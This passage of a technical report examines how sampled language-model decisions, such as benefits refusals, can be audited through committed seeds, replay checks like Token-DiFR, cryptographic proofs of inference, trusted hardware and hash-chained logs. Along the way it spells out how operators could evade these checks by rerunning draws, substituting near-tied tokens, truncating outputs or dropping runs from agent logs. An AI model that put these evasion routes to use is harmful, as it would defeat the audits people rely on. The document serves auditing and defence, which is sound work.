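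If the case number is a serial number, an official can register a refused application again and get a second draw with a valid seed and proof. An identifier that combines the person, the benefit and the period is better because it lets the registry detect the repeat. The registry must also ensure that the agency cannot run cases without registering them, which is a problem of keeping complete records.

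This problem is harder when an applicant sends in a missing document after the draw, because the agency ought to consider it. If the agency kept the old seed, an official could try different descriptions of the new document until one gave the result they wanted. The amended file therefore needs a new commitment and a new beacon round, which means a second draw. The agency should decide in advance who may reopen a file and on what grounds, and it should keep both results on record.

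If the model crashes partway through, the agency runs it again with the same seed, which should give the same answer apart from rounding differences. If the agency used a new seed instead, an official could fake a crash to get another chance at the answer he wanted.

An official who dislikes the result could also withhold it. Lim and Yong leave the penalty for withholding to whoever runs the system. Approving the file automatically after a deadline would protect an applicant from a hostile agency, but an official could then help a friend by withholding a rejection. The agency could instead deposit a copy of its secret key with a court, which could then compute the seed and finish the case.

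Finally, the agency needs a rule for beacon failures. If it were free to either wait for drand or switch to NIST's beacon, it could choose between two seeds whenever both values became available. The frozen rules should therefore specify the substitute and exactly when it applies.

### Why a certified generator is not enough

As a simpler assurance, operators may offer a certificate for their random number generator. Gambling regulators commonly require such a certificate from a testing laboratory. The laboratory collects a large sample of the generator's numbers and checks, for example, that all values come up about equally often and that earlier numbers do not help predict later ones. These tests can detect a badly designed or broken generator, but they do not show how the operator used it on a particular case.

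An official who discards a refusal and runs the file again gets properly random numbers both times, so no test of the generator can reveal the rerun.

Statistical tests do not show who knew the seed and could have computed the numbers in advance. The operator may also run different software from the version the laboratory tested, as in the Hot Lotto fraud. An altered generator can also pass standard tests, as Dahiya and colleagues' did.

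A beacon signature and a VRF proof tie one seed to one case number and one moment, so they provide evidence about a single case. They do not show that the model used that seed. Kroll and colleagues point out that even when an authority has chosen a seed properly, someone still has to verify that the authority's later decisions were based on it.

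## Can a past decision be replayed?

An auditor can check whether a model used a given seed by replaying the case, which means running it again with the same model, input, settings and seed, and comparing the new output with the recorded one. If the provider has set up its servers for repeatable computation, the two should match exactly. On ordinary servers they often differ, even when everyone is honest, because rounding differences change an occasional token. The auditor then needs a check that allows for rounding but still catches manipulation.

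### Why the same seed can give a different text

Computers round the numbers inside a model as they add them, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1004 at each step and rounds it back to 1000, so the total is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1000 from the first pair and 8 from the second, and their sum, 1008, rounds to 1010.

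The order of the additions depends on how busy the server is, because a server saves time by processing many users' requests together in a batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can change the way a graphics processor (GPU) adds a row of four numbers. If the row is alone, the GPU splits it between two cores, which each add one pair. If there are four rows, both cores already have enough work, so each row stays on one core, which adds it from left to right. Another user's request that arrives at the same moment can therefore change the last digits of the scores for the benefits file. Karvonen and colleagues note that in models that send each token to only some of their parts, other requests can also affect which parts process it.

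A server would return the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests, but no user controls what other users send. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 blog post from an AI company, shows that the unpredictable order in which GPU cores finish is not the main cause of differing outputs, though it is a common explanation. Repeating one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result each time.

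Thinking Machines gave the large model Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

Rounding rarely changes a token, but one change is enough to alter the rest of the text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. The two versions of a text typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most had almost no further run of matching tokens. The differences between the Feynman texts were harmless, but a changed token in a passage of reasoning can reverse the decision.

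### Making the computation repeatable

The simplest remedy is to run each case alone. Gond and colleagues point out that this removes the variation but makes a busy server much slower. An agency that decides a few hundred cases a day on its own machines might accept the delay.

Another remedy is to keep the additions in the same order for every batch size. Thinking Machines did this by rewriting the kernels, the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU. With these batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 Feynman runs gave the same text. The kernels are slower because they cannot adapt to the amount of work. Generating 1,000 short texts with a smaller model took 26 seconds by default, 55 seconds with the new kernels and 42 seconds after an improvement to one of them.

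Two popular programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, have since adopted this approach. In Gond and colleagues' tests, SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24 to 36 percent fewer tokens per second than its normal mode. The slowdown also affects users who don't need repeatable output. When 11 requests ran together and only one needed it, the whole batch slowed from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

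Their own system, LLM-42, limits the extra work to the requests that need it:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in the usual fast way, alongside other requests.
2. The model recomputes these tokens in a batch of fixed size, so that the additions always happen in the same order.
3. The server keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched one with the recomputed token, and discards the rest.
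4. It continues from there, and the user receives only checked tokens.

This system generated 911 tokens per second when one of 11 requests needed repeatable output. When every request needed it, the system recomputed at most 11 percent of the tokens in any of eight workloads. A provider could therefore offer repeatable output for benefits decisions without slowing its other customers much.

CoRun keeps the fast kernels but always gives them batches of the same size when generating text, padding any empty places. It processes each prompt separately. For one step of text generation with 32 requests, Zhao and colleagues measured 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CoRun. Overall, CoRun processed 15 to 324 percent more tokens per second than the batch-invariant method.

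CoRun also ties the random numbers to the request instead of its place in the batch, so that a request receives the same numbers even if its place changes. Its guarantee covers only runs with the same model weights, hardware, software and division of work among GPUs. The agency should therefore record all of these when it freezes its system before accepting cases, and the auditor will need a matching machine.

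### What commercial services promise

An agency that buys access to a model usually cannot choose how the provider's servers add numbers. At most, it can send a seed with its request. In their documentation, three large services promise only a "best effort" to return the same result and say that it is not guaranteed.

| Service | Documentation date | Seed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Chat Completions | November 2026 | Accepted but deprecated |
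| OpenAI, Responses | November 2026 | Not among the listed parameters |
| Google Cloud, Gemini models | July 2026 | Accepted |
| Microsoft Azure OpenAI | December 2025 | Accepted as a preview feature |

When OpenAI (2023) introduced the feature, it said that outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, the settings and a "system fingerprint" all matched. The fingerprint is a code that identifies the provider's current configuration, so customers can tell when it has changed. *Create chat completion*, the reference page for OpenAI's older interface, now marks both the seed and the fingerprint as deprecated. OpenAI recommends a newer interface for new projects, and the reference page for that interface, *Create a model response*, lists neither the seed nor the fingerprint.

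According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, the service uses a random seed unless the customer sets one. Even with a set seed, according to Microsoft's *reproducible output*, responses are generally less repeatable when the customer sets a higher limit on their length. Decisions that involve long reasoning are therefore generally harder to replay.

If an interface takes no seed, the agency cannot supply the one it computed from a beacon value and its secret key, and the provider picks the random numbers. If the interface takes a seed on a best-effort basis, a matching replay is good evidence that the service used that seed, at least for a long text. A mismatch proves little, because the provider never promised that replays would match.

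### Checking a recorded text token by token

Replaying a long text from its seed fails easily because one changed token alters everything after it. Karvonen and colleagues avoid this with Token-DiFR, which checks the recorded text instead of generating a new one. The verifier gives the recorded text to a trusted copy of the model and checks, at each position, which token the seed should have produced given the recorded tokens before it. A rounding difference then affects only the token where it occurs.

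The method relies on the Gumbel-max trick, mentioned earlier. The program uses the seed to compute a separate random number for every token in the vocabulary. It turns each number u into noise, g = −ln(−ln u), and picks the token with the highest total:

total for token i = scoreᵢ + T × gᵢ

Here T is the temperature. This rule picks each token with exactly the probability that softmax gives it. The table shows the rule applied to the customer-support example from the beginning, at temperature 1 and with one possible set of noise values.

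| Token | Score | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 2.50 | 0.09 | 2.59 |
| Escalate | 1.35 | 1.03 | 2.38 |
| Ask | 1.00 | −0.19 | 0.81 |
| Deny | −1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 |

The seed selects "look up order". If the record shows that token, its Token-DiFR score is zero. Otherwise the score is the amount by which the recorded token falls short of the winner:

shortfall = highest total − total of the recorded token

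The shortfall is 0.21 if the record shows "escalate" and 2.09 if it shows "deny". If the verifier's top-k or top-p cut-off would have removed the recorded token, the shortfall is infinite, so the method caps it at a fixed maximum.

Karvonen and colleagues measured how large shortfalls get in honest runs by testing three open models on two types of GPU, with two software packages and different ways of dividing the work. For Llama 3.1 8B on its reference machine, excluding tokens that the cut-offs removed, only about one token in 1,000 fell short by more than 0.12, and one in 10,000 by more than 1.9. The verifier averages the shortfall over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than honest runs produce.

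Checking a finished text is also faster than generating one, because the model can process all its tokens at once. Karvonen and colleagues say that a shared seed makes it possible to verify any logged request afterwards. However, the log has to match the way the provider generates text. Some providers use speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. The log would then also have to show what happened to each proposal. Karvonen and colleagues have proposed a check for this case but have not tested it.

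### How well the check works

Karvonen and colleagues' main measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from an altered system has a higher average shortfall than a randomly chosen honest batch. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models to check.

| Tokens in batch | Wrong seed | Weights stored in 4 bits | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1 |
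|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.501 |
| 10 | 0.871 | 0.707 | 0.505 |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.978 | 0.528 |
| 300 | 1.0000 | 0.9993 | 0.556 |
| 10,000 | 1.0000 | 1.0000 | 0.769 |

A wrong seed is therefore the easiest of these changes to detect, which helps an auditor check whether the provider used the prescribed seed. The small temperature change was hard to detect even with 10,000 tokens, although a few thousand were enough when both sides used the same hardware and software. In the single-token case, this change would raise the benefits file's approval probability from 30 to about 32 percent.

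Counting matching tokens is less informative. Karvonen and colleagues report that over 98 percent of tokens match between an honest provider and the verifier. In their detailed results, honest set-ups ranged from 95 to 100 percent, depending on the model and the machines. With the wrong seed, 76 to 85 percent of tokens still matched, because at many positions one token is so much more probable than the rest that the sampler picks it with almost any noise.

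Someone also has to decide which differences count as honest. One software package gave such different results for Qwen3-30B-A3B that the researchers left it out of their main comparison for that model. In November 2025 they used greedy decoding, which needs no seed, to check five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B. Two came close to the numerical precision they advertised, and three differed more. Two of those three used an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of the difference. An agency can prevent disputes over such differences by registering its exact set-up in advance.

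The tolerance for rounding also lets a dishonest provider influence the decision. When the two best tokens at some point in the reasoning have almost equal totals, the provider can take the second-best one, let the model continue, and see whether the new passage ends in the answer it wants. The substitution stays within the tolerance because the shortfall at that point is tiny and every later token matches the seed. If the reasoning contains five such near-ties and each new continuation works like a fresh draw, the provider has six passages to choose from, including the original. For the benefits file, which has an approval probability of p = 0.30, the chance of at least one approval is then 88 percent. Repeatable computation removes this option because every token has to match exactly.

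### Checks of the model's internal calculations

Other methods compare the numbers that a model computes internally. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the numbers in the model's last internal layer, from which the model computes the token scores. It records only the largest ones, because rounding affects these least, and compresses them to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A verifier runs the model over the finished text and compares the results with the record, up to 100 times faster than the text was generated. In experiments with three models, this method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision without a false alarm. Karvonen and colleagues found that its single fixed threshold misses smaller changes, such as quantization.

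Activation-DiFR multiplies the model's activations by a random matrix to produce a short fingerprint. It detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens, while Token-DiFR needed about 300. It also does not need the seed.

But because these methods don't use the seed, an auditor cannot use them to check how the provider picked the tokens. A fingerprint shows only that the recorded text and the internal numbers match. As described earlier, a provider can also produce such a match with text it wrote itself. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, with false alarms held below 1 percent, Activation-DiFR detected a wrong seed with an AUC of 0.51, hardly better than guessing, even with 16 tokens. Token-DiFR reached 0.67 with ten tokens and 0.998 with 100.

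An auditor can still use internal checks to find out, with little computation, whether the provider ran the right model, and can combine them with a seed-based check of the sampling.

### Near-ties in a single decision

Rounding does not change most single-token decisions. In the benefits file, the agency approves if the random number u is below 0.30, and the program drew 0.62. If rounding on the auditor's machine shifts the approval probability from 0.300 to 0.301, the result is still a refusal, as it would be after a shift a hundred times as large. The shift changes the outcome only if u lies between 0.300 and 0.301, which happens once in 1,000 draws.

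If rounding can shift the probability by 0.001 in either direction, the doubtful range runs from 0.299 to 0.301, and one draw in 500 falls into it. An agency with 1,000 such files would have about two near-ties. Karvonen and colleagues express this doubt by treating u as slightly blurred. If the blur has a standard deviation of 0.001 and the recorded u is 0.3005, the probability is 31 percent for approval and 69 percent for refusal, so the auditor cannot call either answer wrong. If u is 0.62, the probability of approval is practically zero, and a recorded approval would be strong evidence of an error or manipulation.

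The agency needs to set a rule for near-ties before it sees any of them, so that officials can't settle them as they like. The rule has to specify whose calculation counts. For example, the agency could register that in a near-tie it will run the case alone on a specified machine and treat that result as final. Or it could approve the file if either its own calculation or the auditor's leads to approval, which would change very few outcomes. Approving every file with u below 0.301 would not help, because there would then be near-ties at 0.301.

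With a reasoning model, near-ties are common because each token is a separate pick. If one token in 100 differs between two honest machines, a 500-token passage contains five differences on average, and only about one passage in 150 contains none. After the first difference, a replay from the seed is roughly a fresh draw. On the benefits file, it would end in approval about 30 percent of the time, even if the recorded refusal was genuine. An auditor who treated a different outcome as proof of cheating would accuse many honest agencies. The auditor should instead apply the token-by-token check to the recorded text.

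### One case or a whole batch

A large batch can pass a check even if one case in it was sampled incorrectly. Karvonen and colleagues recommend batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens for detecting most kinds of misconfiguration, and say that such a check verifies the batch as a whole. Suppose a provider used the wrong seed for one 200-token refusal in a batch of 10,000 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a wrong seed gives an average shortfall of 0.27 per token, so the refusal would raise the batch average by about 0.005. The average for an honest provider was close to zero on one type of GPU and about 0.02 on the other, so an auditor could easily mistake the increase for a difference in hardware.

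To verify the refused applicant's decision, the auditor has to score that text separately. A few hundred tokens of reasoning may be enough to reveal a wrong seed. However, the researchers' batches mixed tokens from different texts, and a very predictable passage would provide less evidence. A one-word answer provides hardly any, as the first row of the results table shows, so in that case it is better for the auditor to check u directly and see how far it is from the threshold.

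An average can also hide a change to the word that states the decision. Suppose a provider generates the reasoning honestly but replaces "refuse" with "approve". If the model gave "refuse" a probability of 0.999 at that point, "approve" would typically fall short by about 7. That adds only 0.014 to an average over 500 tokens. A shortfall of 7 stands out when examined alone, because only about one in 100,000 of the honest Llama tokens that passed the cut-offs fell short by more than 4.3. The auditor should therefore examine the decision token separately, along with any other large shortfall.

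### When the model is no longer available

Every check in this section requires the exact model. Karvonen and colleagues note that outsiders can use their methods only on models whose weights are public. The provider of a closed model can check its own outputs, but an auditor then has to trust the provider's account of the result.

The provider may have withdrawn the model by the time of an appeal. OpenAI's documentation gives August 10, 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-5.2-chat-latest and gpt-5.3-chat-latest. After that date, a customer whose file was refused using one of these models could not replay the decision through the public service, even with a complete log. The agency can avoid this by using a model with public weights and keeping a copy, along with the software and a suitable machine, until the appeal period ends. With a closed model, it would need a contract requiring the provider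 to keep the old version and run it for an auditor on request.

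## Can correct computation be proved without handing over the model?

A provider that keeps its model secret can still prove that it computed a decision correctly, but the proof takes far more computation than the decision. Most existing proofs also don't cover the random choice of tokens. Two systems published in November 2026 do, though neither yet suits an agency that uses a secret model and has to justify a single refusal. Special hardware offers assurance with less computation to anyone who trusts its manufacturer.

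### Linking the commitments

Kroll and colleagues recommend commitments to the decision policy, the input and the outcome. A zero-knowledge proof can then convince an auditor that the sealed policy, applied to the sealed input, gives the sealed outcome, without revealing anything else. The agency can open the input and the outcome for the refused applicant and keep the policy sealed.

A sampled decision needs a fourth commitment, to the seed. Some seeds lead to approval and others to refusal, so a proof that left the seed open would be compatible with either answer. With all four commitments, the provider proves that

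outcome = verdict(text the model writes from the policy, the input and the seed)

The fourth commitment is useful only if nobody could search for a favourable seed beforehand.

To make such a proof, the provider writes the whole calculation as equations between numbers and combines them into polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree at most d have the same value at no more than d points, so a check at a random point almost always exposes a false calculation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a proof system for language models, picks most of these points from about 2¹²⁴ possible values. The auditor checks some random points instead of repeating billions of multiplications. In a zero-knowledge version, the provider also uses random numbers to mask the numbers it reveals.

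### From the file to the verdict

For a sampled decision, the proof has to cover every step at which someone could change the result:

1. **The model's computation.** The proof must show that the registered weights produced the token scores from the complete input. Solberg warns that a provider may put hidden instructions in front of the prompt, in which case the proof is about a different input.
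2. **The temperature and cut-offs.** In the customer-support example, a top-p threshold of 0.9 made a denial impossible. A provider that could apply such a cut-off unnoticed could rule out an answer.
3. **The use of the seed.** The proof must show that the provider picked each token that the committed seed selects.
4. **The end of the text and the verdict.** Suppose the model first leans towards refusal, then checks the income table and approves. A provider that cut the text short could report a refusal. Solberg therefore includes the stopping rule in the proof. A registered program then has to read the verdict from the text. If the auditor can see the text, the auditor can run that program. If the reasoning is secret, the proof has to cover the program too.

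### The first full proofs

Early proofs for large language models were too slow for routine use. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system, took around 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with up to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, an agency with 300 cases a day would need 75 hours of proving time each day.

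Researchers have since reduced the cost by proving only a random part of the computation, and by making full proofs more efficient.

### Proving a random sample of the chunks

In Lim and Yong's method, the provider divides a model run into chunks. Each chunk covers part of one layer, and its output is the input of the next chunk. The provider must commit to the numbers at every chunk boundary before the random challenge exists. It then proves that it computed the chunks selected by the challenge correctly. It always proves the first and last chunks too, because they connect the run to the prompt and the answer.

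Suppose b of the M chunks in between are false and the challenge selects s of them. The chance that it misses every false one is

q = C(M − b, s) / C(M, s)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The chance of catching the provider is 1 − q, which for a single false chunk is simply s/M.

Lim and Yong proved part of a run of Llama-2-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. They divided the run into 163 chunks and proved the first, the last and three of the other 161. Making the proof took 1,259 seconds. Verifying it took 46 seconds and didn't require the weights. A single false chunk among those 161 had a 3/161 (1.9 percent) chance of being caught. Selecting 20 of them instead of three would have raised this to 12 percent.

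A provider may be able to change an answer by falsifying only one chunk of the computation. It can invent the numbers at one boundary and compute everything after them correctly, so that only the chunk ending at that boundary is false. Lim and Yong treat one false chunk as the worst case, though they do not claim that every change of answer is possible this way.

Repeated audits help against a provider that cheats regularly. If it falsifies one chunk in every run, 37 independent audits have an even chance of catching it, and 160 have a 95 percent chance. But the refused applicant has only one file, so for a disputed decision the auditor should ask for proofs of all the chunks. The method allows this if the provider has kept the intermediate results. Lim and Yong did this for TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The last column of the table shows the result of the formula for a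 single false chunk away from the ends.

| Chunks selected | Chunks proved | Proving time | Verification time | Chance of catching one false chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 47 | 63 s | 0.9 s | 0% |
| 2 | 4 of 47 | 159 s | 1.5 s | 4% |
| 5 | 7 of 47 | 277 s | 1.7 s | 11% |
| 10 | 12 of 47 | 325 s | 3.7 s | 22% |
| 45 | 47 of 47 | 1,256 s | 17.7 s | 100% |

One proof can also cover several requests. Proving 12 requests together took 182 seconds, compared with an estimated 1,188 seconds for 12 separate proofs. But all 12 share one random selection of chunks, so the auditor gets only one chance to catch a false chunk instead of 12.

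The 70-billion-parameter run is still far from a usable service. It was limited to eight tokens of text, and the proving time excludes the model run, which took 97.4 percent of the total time per request, or about 13 hours if proving took up the rest. The prototype also does not hide the weights. Whoever creates the setup parameters for its commitments may be able to forge proofs, and the researchers generated these parameters themselves for the test.

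The method does not yet prove random sampling either. The model always takes the most probable token, so there is no seed to check. The model is also a fixed-point version of the original, calculating with whole numbers on a fixed scale.

### Opening a few entries of the trace

Anchuri and colleagues use random checks instead of proofs of the arithmetic. The provider commits to the execution trace, a list of the values of all the model's neurons during the run. The auditor picks a random neuron in the last layer and recomputes its value from the neurons that feed into it, using the true weights. The auditor then picks one of those neurons at random and repeats the check until the path reaches the input.

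The method checks a whole path because a substitute model's values typically differ noticeably only in the later layers, so checking one random neuron would often miss the difference. Opening so few values cuts the proving time from minutes to milliseconds, although the proofs are moderately larger than full cryptographic ones. In experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the check never passed a model that behaved very differently. It also caught the researchers' attempts to forge traces, for example by working backwards from a false output. They conjecture that forgery is hard but have not proved it.

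This check is meant to detect a substituted model. It does not show how the provider picked the tokens, so an official could choose a refusal from four honest runs and it would still pass. The provider also has to disclose some of the values unencrypted, which reveals information about the model.

Anchuri and colleagues also describe a procedure for two servers that run the same model, at least one of them honestly. If the results differ, a referee repeatedly halves the disputed part of the calculation until one small step remains, and then checks that step. Twenty rounds would be enough for a million steps. But the second server needs the weights too, so the provider would have to share its model with whoever runs that server.

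### Full proofs for larger models

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and then prove that a reply came from it. FlashProve proves the full calculation without revealing the weights. Its developers tested it on a Llama 4 model with about 400 billion parameters, about 16 billion of which are active for each token.

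*Maverick* (2026) reports that proving one token after a 1,024-token prompt takes 58.8 seconds on one GPU, and verification takes about 21 seconds. Solberg calculates from a batch of 24 such prompts that FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second, or about nine seconds per prompt. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference.

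By default, FlashProve shows that one token was the model's most probable choice. An agency that uses greedy decoding and a one-word answer could therefore prove a refusal if the file is short enough. Solberg points out that FlashProve does not check sampling and that it accepts a truncated reply as a complete, shorter one.

### Proving the random choice itself

Solberg's system does prove the sampling. It turns the token probabilities into whole numbers, giving 4,096 to the most probable token and proportionally smaller numbers to the others. The table shows these numbers for the customer-support example at temperature 1.

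| Token | Share | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Look up order | 4,096 | 0 to 4,095 |
| Escalate | 1,299 | 4,096 to 5,394 |
| Ask | 914 | 5,395 to 6,308 |
| Deny | 124 | 6,309 to 6,432 |

The system computes a random number u from the seed and the token's position, multiplies it by the total of 6,433, and rounds down. For u = 0.62, the result is 3,988, which selects "look up order". Because everyone calculates with the same whole numbers, there are no near-ties to dispute. In tests on a small model, the verifier rejected a proof whose tokens did not follow from the seed.

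Sampling adds almost no time to the proof. For a 32-billion-parameter model and 4,096 tokens of prompt and answer, the proof took 92.3 seconds with sampling at temperature 1 and 92.5 seconds with greedy decoding, a difference within normal variation. Solberg estimates that each proof costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. At that rate, an agency could prove the computation behind 1,000 decisions for about $64, in about 26 hours on one GPU.

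The system does not support top-k or top-p sampling, so an agency that uses either would have to change its settings. It does exclude tokens less than about 1/8,000 as probable as the most probable token.

Its seed comes partly from a number that the provider's client chooses, which protects the client from the provider. For the benefits file, though, the client is the agency, which may want a particular answer and could try many numbers to get it. The number should instead come from the agency's VRF and a future beacon value. Solberg also notes that a provider could refuse requests until it gets a number it likes. Clients can count refusals, or withhold the number until the provider has committed to answering.

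The proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the model's weights, and about 19,000 proofs are enough to reconstruct all of them. An agency that handled 300 cases a day and published its proofs would reveal all the weights in about two months. Solberg therefore recommends the system only for models whose weights are public. An auditor could replay those models instead, but would need suitable hardware, whereas checking a proof takes 19 seconds on a single processor core. Each proof is about 135 megabytes.

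*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system designed to prove that tokens were sampled correctly, including with top-p, while hiding the model's weights, instructions and reasoning. It checks random samples of the calculation and of the tokens. At its default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply without risking detection. If at least half are wrong, each sampled token has at least an even chance of revealing an error. With 105 samples, a provider that made 2⁶⁴ attempts would still have less than one chance in a trillion of passing the check.

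A stricter limit of 10 percent requires about 6.6 times as much proving work and would still allow 49 wrong tokens in a 500-token text. Even one could reverse the decision. Song explicitly excludes such small changes from the guarantee. It also explicitly excludes a provider that searches for a favourable value of its own random contribution. The fastest version took 450 seconds to prove a run of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and it is not yet known whether that version keeps everything secret.

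### Which model does the proof describe?

Most of these systems prove the computation of a whole-number version of the model, because ordinary computer arithmetic rounds differently from run to run. In Solberg's tests, the 32-billion-parameter model and its whole-number version had the same most probable token at 86.3 percent of positions. Lim and Yong measured about 85 percent for TinyLlama.

The whole-number version may therefore give the benefits file a different approval probability than the original model does. An agency that wants proofs has to use the whole-number version for its decisions and register it beforehand. If it decided the case with the original model, a later proof about the whole-number version would not show that the refusal was correct.

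Song's system avoids this problem by checking the ordinary run. It recomputes each sampled part from the provider's recorded inputs and allows only for rounding in that part. It can therefore work with existing services, but it guarantees only a limit on how much of the run may be wrong, not that every token is correct.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected part of a processor that shields a running program from the machine's owner. It can also report which program it is running:

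1. The hardware computes a hash of the software as it loads.
2. It signs this hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The program can add hashes of the model, the case file, the seed and the output to the signed report.
3. The auditor checks the signature and compares the software's hash with the one the agency registered.

In the Hot Lotto fraud, the machines were running different software from what outside experts had verified. A report of this kind can reveal such a swap if it covers the altered file. If the registered program also computes the seed, applies the cut-offs and reads the verdict, the report covers every step of a sampled decision without revealing the model's weights.

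A TEE runs the ordinary model once and needs no whole-number version. It typically adds a fraction of the model's normal running time, while Solberg's full proofs took 17 to 68 times as long as running the model, depending on the model and text length. A TEE is currently the more practical option for a provider with a large secret model.

But the auditor has to trust the hardware, which Song says includes trusting the manufacturer's master keys, the chip's built-in software and its resistance to side channels (clues such as timing or power use that leak secrets). Researchers have repeatedly broken TEEs through side channels, software flaws and physical access. Physical access is a particular concern because the suspected party may own the machine. Someone who extracts a signing key can produce genuine-looking reports for runs that never took place, so the auditor needs to check that the manufacturer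 has not withdrawn the key and that the chip's software is up to date. Song adds that this approach ties the provider to particular GPUs and excludes some other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs.

A TEE also does not make the registered program correct. If the program has a flaw that lets an official choose the seed, the hardware will still correctly attest that the flawed program ran. An independent reviewer has to examine the source code and confirm that it produces the registered hash.

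### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that a computation was done correctly does not show that it was the only one run. If the agency can obtain four valid seeds for the refused file, it can run the model with each seed, look at the four answers, and then generate and file a correct proof of only the refusal it prefers. A TEE can count its own runs, but the operator may have a second machine or restore the first to an earlier state.

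A proof of correct computation does not show that the policy was sound. If the agency's sealed instructions told the model to refuse applicants from a certain neighbourhood, the provider could prove that the model followed them exactly, and the zero-knowledge property would keep them hidden from the applicant. A court deciding whether the refusal was lawful needs to read the instructions, in confidence if necessary.

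## How can an auditor know that no run is missing?

An auditor can be sure that no run is missing only if someone outside the operator's control also recorded the runs. Seeds, replays and cryptographic proofs can be used to check only the draw that the operator kept.

A proof in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) implies that an auditor who reads only what the agency wrote can't tell whether a run is missing. If the agency draws four times on a file and logs only the last draw, its records are identical to those it would have written had it drawn once. Signatures don't help, because the agency's signatures on the entries it did write are valid either way.

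### What the record of one decision should contain

The table lists what an auditor needs for a single decision and what each item helps to check.

| Item in the record | What it helps to check |
|---|---|
| Complete case file and full prompt, including hidden instructions | Right input; merits |
| Exact model version, software, hardware and numerical precision | Right model |
| Temperature, cut-offs and length limit | Right settings |
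| Seed and its origin, such as the beacon round and VRF proof | Honest randomness |
| Complete output, including any reasoning | Model and randomness, by replay; merits |
| Every attempt, with its start, end and reason | Number of draws |
| Rule that turned the output into a decision | Right procedure; use of several draws |
| Any human change, with the person's name and reason | Who made the decision; merits |

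The record should include human steps because a caseworker can overrule the model or ask for another run. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) argues that problems often start outside the model, and that incomplete records can lead a reviewer to look in the wrong place. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, 2026) combines technical records with approvals and waivers so that an organisation can see who authorised a change.

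The agency should also open the entry for a sampled decision before the model runs, because an official who writes it afterwards already knows the answer and can choose whether to record the run. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes similar compliance guidance to create each record at the time of the event instead of reconstructing it at the end.

### Hash chains

A hash chain makes edits to a log visible by including the previous entry's hash in each new one:

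hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, content of entry n)

If an official changes entry 40 in a log of 100 entries, the hashes of that entry and the 60 after it change. An auditor who wrote down the last hash beforehand will notice.

An auditor who has no earlier hash cannot detect a deleted run, because whoever controls the log can recompute the whole chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screening system for genetic designs, acknowledges this weakness in its own log and adds that someone can also cut entries off the end, since the remaining entries still form a valid chain. An outsider therefore has to hold both the latest hash and the number of entries. *Mandato* (2026), a system for controlling AI agents, has an outside service timestamp the log at intervals. If the benefits agency did this only at midnight, an official could rerun a file all afternoon and rebuild that day's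 chain before anyone outside had a copy.

A hash chain can be incomplete even if nobody has rewritten it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied harnesses, the programs that run AI agents and usually write their logs. They made one harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in 14 others, and its hash chain passed verification in all 28. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for AI agents, explicitly lists completeness as a non-goal.

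Runs can go missing without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejects a reply that contains several tool calls at once and logs neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of tests, Dai and colleagues found that it had left rejected replies out of its records in 19 of 28 runs.

Reading a record closely is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second record. When Dai and colleagues changed one passage in each of 115 records, one AI reader flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the clean ones. Another flagged 85 percent of the altered records but 42 percent of the clean ones. Three human readers, deciding by majority vote, flagged 37 percent of the altered records and 10 percent of the clean ones.

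### Public logs with outside witnesses

Certificate Transparency, a system that protects web browsing, shows how outsiders can keep a log's operator honest. Websites prove their identity with certificates from certification authorities. If an authority issues a certificate for a bank's website to a criminal, the criminal can impersonate the bank. Authorities therefore submit their certificates to public logs, where the bank can look for certificates for its website that it did not request.

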